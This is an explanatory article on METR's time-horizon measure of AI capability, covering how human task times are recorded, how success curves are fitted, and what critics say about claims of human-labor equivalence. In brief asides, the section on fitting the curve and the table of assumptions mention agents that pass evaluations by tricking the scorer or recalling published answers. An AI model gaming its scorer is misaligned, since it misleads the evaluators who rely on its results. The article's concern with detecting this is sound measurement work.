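# When measuring AI capability in human-labor equivalents misleads

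## What human-labor equivalents are and what they are used to claim

A human-labor equivalent expresses what an AI system can do as an amount of human work, measured in hours, workers, person-years or wages. Researchers, companies and journalists use these figures to describe how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve, and then to argue about jobs, the pace of research and the dangers of AI. The most widely quoted come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the abilities and safety of advanced AI models.

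METR uses the term "time horizon" for how long a suitably skilled person would take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks. This means that if a task of this sort would take such a person 27 hours, METR expects the best model to succeed at it about half the time. The tasks are checkable, meaning that someone can score the result quickly and clearly, often with a program.

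Succeeding "half the time" on tasks of a given length can mean always completing some and always failing others. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will complete a particular task.

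Readers usually take the number to mean more than this. Two days after METR's update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) rounded the 27-hour result, about three and a half eight-hour days, up to a working week. The headline also mentioned that AI still fails at judgment, but it omitted the one-in-two odds.

### The hours belong to the person

The hours in an AI's time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. The most common misreading is that an AI with a 27-hour horizon works unattended for 27 hours. METR rejects this reading, but *AI Task Horizons*, an interactive chart for a course on tracking AI, describes its data as predictions of how long agents "can operate before encountering failures".

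The AI's own running time is a separate quantity and is usually much shorter. AI agents (models that take actions on a computer, step by step) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one attempt where a person would write, run and revise it, and they look fewer things up. If that ratio holds for very long tasks, an agent could do 27 hours' worth of human work in less than one working day. Reading the 27 hours as the AI's running time therefore implies that it can work for that long, which nobody measured, and ignores its speed. Likewise, an agent that ran for a week on a job that takes a person an hour would not have shown that it can do long tasks.

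METR does not treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Work that can be divided this way is parallel labor. Debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault, is serial labor, because the steps must follow one another. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, wrote for METR in January 2026 that a time horizon is the amount of serial human labor an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

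### Four kinds of equivalent

Task length, with the 27 hours as its current example, is only one way to put AI into units of labor.

Another human-labor equivalent is hours saved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points to an exploratory analysis that uses transcripts of coding agents at work to estimate how much time the agents save their users. Such an estimate measures uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. Unlike a time horizon, it requires a view of how long a particular user would have taken on a particular job without help.

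People also count workers or person-years, where a person-year is the work one person does in a year, taken here as 2,000 hours. For example, they may claim that a data center "equals" some number of researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a related milestone that doesn't involve a headcount, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which they expect in 2027. They define it as arriving roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

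Wage cost measures work by what a person would be paid to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of 1,400 freelance software jobs from the marketplace Upwork, with real payouts totaling more than $1 million. Researchers can then state a model's result as the total fees for the jobs it got right.

These units do not convert into one another as neatly as their names suggest. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and how often a model succeeded at it, even though price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours. Kwa admits not knowing why.

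### Why anyone wants such a unit

Researchers usually measure AI with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which a model gets a percentage score. As developers improve their models, scores eventually cluster near 100%, or near the highest score that errors in the test allow, and the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones. A harder benchmark replaces it, and 40% on the new test has no fixed relation to 90% on the old one. David Rein of METR told Filan (2026), in *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that researchers who wanted to follow progress over many years had no single scale on which to plot it and had to compare the difficulty of whole benchmarks by intuition. Kwa and colleagues add that the makers of some tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, filtered their questions against the best models of the day, which biases any comparison with people.

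Hours seem to solve this, because everyone knows what an hour is and the scale has no upper limit. Tasks in the original METR study range from picking the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds), through finding a fact on Wikipedia (1 minute) and writing a script to convert a data file (56 minutes), to making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours). Using one scale let Kwa and colleagues place GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 seconds and o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes, and ask when a model would reach a month of work, or 167 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, calls this the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

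Rein gives another reason, based on the unit's purpose. By 2025 models could solve Olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, but they still failed at slightly complicated errands. A scale based on how few people can answer a question would miss that weakness. METR therefore times people who already have the relevant expertise, hoping that the time then reflects something like the number of actions a task requires, and so comes closer to measuring the ability to carry a job through. Rein presents this as an intuition and says it is hard to pin down.

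Researchers dispute whether hours of human time can measure how much AI capability has improved. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that talk of big leaps and small increments requires an interval scale, and that AI capability has none. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one more unit always means the same amount of change. A statistical reanalysis by Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a concrete reason to doubt that hours of human time are such a scale, though they look like one: going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

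### How the METR graph became famous

Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of describing AI by human time horizons to Richard Ngo, with similar concepts in work by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. METR's graph made it famous. It appeared on 19 March 2025, with release dates along the bottom and time horizons up the side, and it showed a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. (Doubling time is the calendar time in which the best time horizon doubles; Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 3.6 months.)

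Within weeks, people were discussing METR's graph without the report's qualifications. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis found the technical report mostly careful about its scope. METR's blog and tweets were less careful, and other people's posts went further still. In the tweets they had seen, nobody considered that a graph of software tasks might not hold for other cognitive tasks. They also thought the vertical axis made little sense, because songwriting, for example, would have no clear place on it. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, and Leonard Cohen spent half a decade, on and off, on "Hallelujah".

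The graph spread widely despite this. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal, and notes that people who share it often imply that AI may soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers. It also reaches policymakers, since it is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to Fox in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. By February 2026, when METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, markets were moving on small changes in AI assessments, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). In the same report, Joel Becker of METR said that the staff were "increasingly nervous" about the measurements.

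METR first announced a time horizon of more than 14 hours for that model. On 3 March it corrected a calculation error, and two days later Cotra gave the figure as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Meanwhile, Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, had listed myths about the graph, starting with the belief that it measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs.

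Witkin would discard the graph because METR timed too few people, and the wrong ones. Kwa replies that the important result was always the slope, not the horizon of any single model. The evidence so far favors Kwa on that point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. The horizons changed far more than the doubling time. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a nominal 27 hours could be anywhere between about 12 and 62. The claim that "AI can do a 27-hour task" relies on the horizon, which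 is the less certain of the two quantities.

### Doing the task and replacing the person

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, likely marks the onset of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines that as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". This is a claim about substitutability, which is how far AI work can replace human work in a real setting without loss of the result, and a time horizon does not measure that.

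METR gives three reasons that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. The horizon is based on how long tasks take someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be much faster. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve other people and have results that no program can score. Kwa adds that reliability matters, because some work is worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

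In practice, too, a model may be able to do a task without being able to replace the person who does it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capability. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update included the job of designing new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

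An AI that cannot replace anyone can still change a lot. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Anthropic still employs human researchers. A time horizon or a failed employee test would not have revealed that speedup, because neither measures what people and AI get done together.

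### From the stopwatch to the forecast

A claim about jobs or danger that rests on human hours depends on several steps, each of which requires an assumption. Researchers first time paid people, called baseliners, as they do a set of test tasks. The AI then attempts the same tasks. Researchers plot the AI's probability of success against the human time for the task, and read the horizon off this success curve. Everything after that is an argument about the world outside the test.

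| Step | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Researchers time people | The baseliners take about as long as the people who would really do the work. |
| The AI attempts the tasks | A passing score means that the AI did the job, and did not recall a published answer or trick the scorer. |
| Researchers fit a number | Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, regularly enough for one number to describe the curve. |
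| Someone applies the number to real work | The test tasks resemble the work in question. |
| Real work becomes productivity | The time people spend instructing, checking and repairing the AI's work does not eat up the time it saves. |
| Productivity becomes economic change | Saved hours turn into more output or lower cost, and do not pile up behind work that AI cannot do. |
| Capability becomes risk | Human hours track what makes a harmful project difficult. |

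Two terms apply to the middle of the table. The task distribution is the population of tasks that a test suite is meant to represent. Marcus and Davis illustrate how much results depend on it. They think one could assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, averaging 30 seconds and 20 minutes of human time, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. Construct validity is whether a measure captures what people take it to measure. A horizon could accurately summarize METR's suite and still lack construct validity as a measure of, for example, the ability to do an engineer's job. Naam (2026) makes roughly that criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons on real work.

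Small differences early in the chain can become very large by the end. The AI Futures Project, the group to which Lifland and colleagues belong, has a forecasting model that extrapolates time horizons to predict when an AI that automates coding will arrive. Kwa points out that a single parameter in the model, for how much harder or easier each further doubling gets, can move that date from 2028 to 2050, and that researchers have little data for setting it.

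## Timing how long people take

The hours in a human-labor equivalent come from timing people as they do a task. Two competent people can easily differ by a factor of two on the same task, so whoever builds the measure has to decide whose time counts, how much those people may know beforehand, how to pay them, and what to do about the ones who give up. Some of these decisions change the result by a quarter, others by a factor of ten or more.

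### How METR runs the clock

METR's original tasks came in three sets, and it timed each set differently. The largest was HCAST, 97 mostly software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues describe the people timed on it as professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They were new to each project and worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, while METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. METR collected roughly 460 attempts, four or five per task. The 286 successful attempts gave about three usable times per task, and METR took the geometric mean of those as the task's human time.

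The 66 shortest tasks take only seconds. METR's usual setup would add seconds or tens of seconds to each measurement, so METR's staff did these tasks on a special web page that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions.

For seven machine-learning research tasks, METR set the time at eight hours instead of measuring how long people took. It told people to score as high as they could in that time, and set the AI's pass mark at the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours. An "8-hour task" can therefore mean that people needed eight hours or that METR stopped them after eight. People could also use AI tools on these seven tasks, which may have raised the pass mark.

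The suite has since grown to about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks, according to a March note by METR (2026). Fithian analyzed 228 of them. The human time is an expert's estimate for about 29% of those 228 tasks, compared with 12% (21 of 169) in the original study.

METR also watched 50 recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A "10-minute task" may therefore contain as little as two and a half minutes of work. The times for the seconds-long tasks exclude most of this reading, so tasks of a few minutes look longer by comparison than they should.

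### Newcomers and insiders

The largest error METR has measured comes from context, meaning what an experienced employee knows about a project that the task description leaves out. Kwa and colleagues took real issues (requests for a fix or a change) from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the maintainers' times with those of outside baseliners. On the four issues with times from both groups, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster.

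| Issue | Maintainer | Newcomer | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error caused by a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
| One half of an issue that METR split in two | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

The newcomer's 113 minutes on the weighting problem produced work that still needed changes before METR could use it.

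Suppose a task takes a baseliner 8 hours, and an AI succeeds at such tasks half the time. METR would report an 8-hour horizon for that AI. If the project's maintainer is five times faster than the baseliner, the maintainer would finish the same task in 1 hour 36 minutes, or in about 27 minutes if 18 times faster. A manager who gives the task to the AI saves at most the maintainer's time, because the maintainer would otherwise have done it.

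These ratios probably do not hold for long tasks, though. The differences in the table vary much less than the ratios, as one would expect if newcomers spend an hour or so getting oriented and then work at about the maintainer's pace. If so, the 8-hour task would take the maintainer six and a half to seven hours.

Four short issues can't settle this, but another METR comparison points the same way. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR timed newcomers on six of the issues. Annotators had put four of them at under 15 minutes, which METR counted as 3.9 minutes, and newcomers averaged 33 minutes, about eight times as long. Annotators had put the other two at one to four hours, which METR counted as 120 minutes, and newcomers averaged 132 minutes, 10% longer. A few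 hours with the code is still far less than years of maintaining it, and nobody has published timings of insiders on day-long tasks.

Whether to use newcomers' or maintainers' times depends on the purpose. The AI models that METR ran on its own issues did about as well as expected from the newcomers' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. In 30 runs, they never properly completed a comment-writing job that took a maintainer five minutes. METR concludes that a time horizon corresponds better to the labor of someone with little context.

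*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR should have gone further and concluded that it was measuring the wrong thing. People who know the code do most software work, so a forecast of automation should compare AI with them, on tasks that require such knowledge. METR instead designs its tasks to need little context, which makes the comparison fairer to people new to the code but still leaves out people who know it. The objection is sound for estimating what labor an AI could save a company, but weaker for predicting which tasks the AI will pass.

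### Who gets hired, and how they are paid

METR recruited the 140 engineers in its HCAST sample mainly through its employees' professional networks, and each engineer attempted about four tasks. Witkin calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalize from about three such people per task to software engineers as a whole, let alone to "humans".

METR drew its small sample from one circle, so the recorded times could be too long or too short. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer. If so, the times are too short for average engineers. Engineers at leading AI companies would be faster than the baseliners, so the times are too long for them. Some baseliners also got tasks only loosely related to their expertise, which would have slowed them down.

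Witkin also objects that baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, so a slower worker earned more. METR offered a bonus for success, worth half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and another for beating everyone else's time, worth the full rate times that average. Witkin argues that the speed bonus was too unlikely to matter, and a simple calculation partly supports this. On a task that takes four hours on average, finishing an hour sooner costs one hour's pay, while the speed bonus is worth four hours' pay. Hurrying therefore pays only if it raises the chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points.

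Hourly pay may have lengthened successful attempts if baseliners had nothing else to do with the hour. But Kwa and colleagues report that the scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early, because they could then move to a task where they expected to earn more. Since METR discards failures, people who were slow or stuck would drop out of the record, and the remaining times would be too short. Nobody has measured how much either incentive changed the recorded times.

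### Failed attempts and averages

Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter. Suppose two people finish a task in 3 and 4 hours, and a third gives up after 6. METR would record 3.5 hours, the geometric mean of the two successes. But the third person would have needed more than 6 hours. Even if that person's true time were only just above 6, the geometric mean of all three would be 4.2 hours, a fifth more. Survival analysis, a statistical method, accounts for such cases by treating the time spent on an unfinished attempt as a lower limit.

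METR had reasons for excluding failed attempts. Many people failed because they lacked the expertise, got bored or were interrupted, and such failures reveal little about the task. Including them can change the results drastically. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for AI, and got about 1.5 hours. A horizon of around eight hours would have been natural, since METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low, but they accept that dropping failures biases the task lengths downward. The bias is worst on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeeded.

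ErnestScribbler estimates that taking failed attempts into account raises the AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the same held for a nominal horizon of 27 hours, the adjusted horizon would be 35 to 40 hours.

Any measure that compares AI with people's success rates is even more sensitive to how well those people perform. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* bases its horizon on where the success curves of the AI and METR's baseliners cross, which produces the absurd figure in its title. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be 35.9 minutes. The estimated date when AI reaches human level would move far less, from early to late 2026.

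The choice of average matters less. If three people take 2, 4 and 8 hours, the arithmetic mean is 4.7 hours and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 4. Across METR's data, the arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher, according to Thomas Kwa's January note for METR. METR prefers the geometric mean because the logarithms of people's times roughly follow a bell curve, and because it predicts AI success better. Someone budgeting for a hundred such jobs needs the arithmetic mean, because they pay for total hours. Multiplying METR's task lengths by a wage would therefore underestimate the labor cost by about a fifth.

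### When nobody finishes

For tasks without a successful baseline, METR's researchers estimate the time from the length of similar tasks and of trial runs that did not follow the strict rules. Barry, commenting on METR's statistical model, recalls hearing that for tasks with both an estimate and measured times, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of the average measured time. If this second-hand figure is right, four in ten tasks estimated at 27 hours take people under 9 hours or over 81.

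Cotra notes that long tasks more often have guessed times than short ones, and the newest models' horizons depend on the long tasks. Replacing the guesses with measured times is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, or 1.6 person-years, even if nobody fails. At HCAST's rates, that costs $160,000 to $320,000 before bonuses.

Language models can estimate these times at very little cost. The maker of WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems, could not afford baseliners and asked four models how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach various scores. The models' answers sometimes differed by more than a factor of 10. The maker had already recorded personal estimates for three of the problems, and these were lower than the models' by a factor of 3 for the easiest score and 8 for the hardest. The models' estimates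 gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 38 hours, compared with METR's figure of 12. Nobody has timed a person on any of these problems, so both sets of estimates are untested.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, infer human times from AI results instead. They record which models pass which tasks and fit a standard formula from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

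Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A task that only the best models pass gets a high b. They use METR's tasks to convert b into human time. On those tasks, b accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of b multiplies the time by about 2.26. They can then assign a human time to any task that enough models have attempted, without hiring people to do it.

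BRIDGE makes it easy to extend METR's scale to other benchmarks, but it can't identify tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, or the reverse. When METR scrambled the file names in a search task, people needed 53 minutes instead of 24, while the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. From o1's results alone, BRIDGE would have ranked the scrambled version as quicker for people. Liu and colleagues also find that horizons double about every six months and describe this as independent validation of METR's trend. It is only partly independent, because METR's human times set their scale and any distortion in those times carries over.

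### Errors that cancel and errors that bend the trend

If METR's human task times were all double their true values, every model's horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same, so METR worries less about constant errors. Kwa and colleagues use o1 as an example, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. At that pace, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

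An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task is different. Suppose the correct time t′ is related to the recorded time t by

t′ = c · t^k

The constant c changes every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. The exponent k changes a doubling time of D to D/k. Kwa argues that even a sizable error of this sort would have little effect, because METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. If the times for the longest tasks were too high by a factor of two relative to those for the shortest, k would be 0.92 and the doubling time would rise from 207 days to 224.

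The defense is much weaker for recent progress. Eight hours is only 16 times as long as 30 minutes, and the same twofold error within that range gives a k of 0.75, which makes the doubling time a third longer. Kwa reports a similar warning from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in estimating how long they take could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

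This has happened with other estimates of human time. The annotators' estimates for SWE-bench Verified were far too short for newcomers on easy issues and about right on hard ones, which lowered the time horizons of weaker models. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on that benchmark and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024, and METR thinks the annotators' estimates may be the reason. On WeirdML, correcting language models' estimates of human time with the benchmark maker's own estimates lengthened the doubling time from 4.8 months to 5.7.

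Witkin also expects METR's trend to overstate the rate of progress, because people with the right expertise would finish long tasks much faster, while very short tasks can't get much shorter. The few measurements point the other way. On both METR's repository and SWE-bench Verified, familiarity with the code saved the largest proportion of time on the shortest tasks, so timing people who know the code would show time horizons doubling faster. Leaving out people's failed attempts also makes progress look slower, because it reduces the measured times of the longest tasks most.

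Witkin argues that METR's confidence intervals ignore uncertainty in the human times, and that the intervals for those times would be "enormous". METR did treat each task's time as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler let the times vary to reflect the small number of attempts, the failures and the guesses, the intervals around the models' horizons widened by only 14%, because random errors on many tasks largely average out. An error shared by all the baseliners does not average out, so it could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 while barely changing the doubling time.

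Agreement with other benchmarks supports the trend less than it seems to. In a reply to a reader on Transformer, which published the article, Witkin points out that annotators guessed many of the human times on those benchmarks, so the errors in those estimates may resemble METR's.

METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, which is the one bias ErnestScribbler could not test. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary baseliner's, so recent horizons would be too low and AI would be improving faster than the graph shows. Testing this requires knowing who attempted which task, so that the same people can be compared on short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

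## Turning success rates into a time horizon

METR gets the time horizon from a curve it fits to the AI's passes and failures. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, many statements about what an AI can do reliably come from the curve's assumed shape, and few counted successes support them.

### Fitting the curve

An agent gets six to eight attempts at each task. Some tasks produce a score instead of a pass or fail, and for these METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. METR's staff also review suspicious runs, in case the agent passed by tricking the scorer.

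METR assumes that every doubling of a task's human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so success and failure are equally likely. Halving t adds β to the log-odds of success.

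For example, if h = 27 hours and β = 0.6, halving the task's length multiplies the odds of success by e^0.6, or 1.82. The AI would succeed at 65% of tasks that take a person 13.5 hours and 35% of those that take 54 hours.

To find h and β for a real model, METR chooses the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so sixteen similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. The formula uses a straight line for convenience, but Fithian finds that the real relation between human time and difficulty for AI is uneven.

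### The same AI at 80%, 95% and 99%

Rearranging the formula gives the length of task at which the AI reaches any chosen success rate:

t = h / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, which reduces the AI's headline horizon of 27 hours to 5.4 hours. The same AI has a horizon of 54 minutes at 95% success, where the odds are 19 to 1, and 8 minutes at 99%.

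The value of β depends on the base of the logarithm, so anyone repeating this calculation with a published slope needs to know which base it uses. METR's own formula uses natural logarithms, and a β of 0.6 in that formula gives an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours instead of 5.4. Dividing a base-2 slope by 0.693 converts it to the natural-log version, so 0.6 becomes 0.87.

The illustration is close to what METR found for earlier models. Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. The ratio was about ten for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was 12 hours and whose 80% horizon works out at roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. With a curve that shallow, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of only about 2.6 hours.

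The 80% horizon is also less directly measured than it looks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit the short tasks and the long tasks separately. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so an 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon implies a 20% horizon five times longer, in this case 134 hours. Kwa points out in the January note for METR that a model that improves at tasks near its 20% horizon can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. Kwa describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought, meant as a check on the trend, and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

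### Why there is no 99% figure

Many jobs need a success rate above 80%, so a 99% time horizon would be more useful. METR doesn't publish one. Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of human time, and METR's whole suite had about 230 in March 2026. Even with 300 tasks, a model that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only three on average. If the tasks resembled one another, they could easily miss the kind of problem that causes the AI to fail in actual use.

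The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them reject every correct answer, no model can score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon is zero. Because the tasks would need to be very short, METR expects that it would be hard to design them and to measure how long people take on them.

People also fail at trivial tasks, at a rate between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 according to research mentioned in METR's March note, so a skilled person might not have much of a 99% horizon either. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others, since the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days in the 2025 study and the 50% horizon every 207. That expectation is reasonable, but it extrapolates from 80% to 99%. The 8-minute horizon in the example above comes from the formula, and nobody has observed it.

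### Better results, shorter horizon

With the values used above, the logistic curve gives a one-minute task a 99.8% chance of success, but real models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. In the calculation that picks h and β, a failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success counts about ten times as heavily as a failure on one with a predicted 50% chance. A shallower slope reduces this penalty, so these failures flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one.

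METR showed how strong this effect is by changing the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were strictly better, so mistakes on easy tasks had accounted for a quarter of the original figure. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

This happens mainly to the strongest models. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little data to constrain the long-task end of the curve when the short-task end shifted. A penalty on steep slopes in METR's code, which METR corrected on 3 March, worked in the same way. It made every curve slightly too shallow and had raised recent models' 50% horizons by as much as a quarter.

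METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. One gave all models the same slope, and another capped success at 99.5% to allow for occasional mistakes. Others used curves with fatter tails, or a rolling average of success rates among tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The largest of these changes would lower a 50% horizon of 27 hours to 17.5 and raise an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours to almost 11.

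METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the rest. The version with a single slope for all models predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. This is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is much more consistent than another because its 80% horizon is closer to its 50% horizon.

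The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Without them, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few machine-learning research tasks account for nearly all of that drop, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is probably just good at optimization problems, and the suite happened to include several long ones.

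Errors in the human times also distort the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. With errors this large, the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR tested the effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this suggests a 50% horizon 25% to 40% lower. This estimate is very uncertain, because doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

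ErnestScribbler's correction for people's failed attempts has the opposite effect, raising horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's note lists those failures among the things it did not model. Multiplying the two corrections gives horizons between 23% lower and 10% higher. This is rough arithmetic on two separate analyses, but it suggests that applying only one correction could make a figure less accurate.

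### How wide the intervals are

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples from the existing data and recalculating the time horizon for each. Each sample is built by drawing task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, with repeats allowed. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. The method shows how much the estimated horizon depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite.

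METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had "no idea" whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. The estimate is 2.7 times the lower limit, while the upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate. The interval is lopsided because the suite had many tasks that Opus 4.5 could do and few that were clearly too hard for it, so some of the random samples had hardly any difficult tasks to limit the horizon.

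In January 2026, METR (2026) narrowed the intervals for recent models by enlarging the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the new suite could measure. Its interval reached 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task. The upper end of that interval comes from extending the curve, since no task in the suite is long enough to test it.

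By June, METR could not set an upper limit on the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model passed some that no public model had passed before. METR concluded, partly from information provided by Anthropic, that the model's abilities were consistent with the existing trend. Without assigning the model a number of hours, METR also concluded that it was likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

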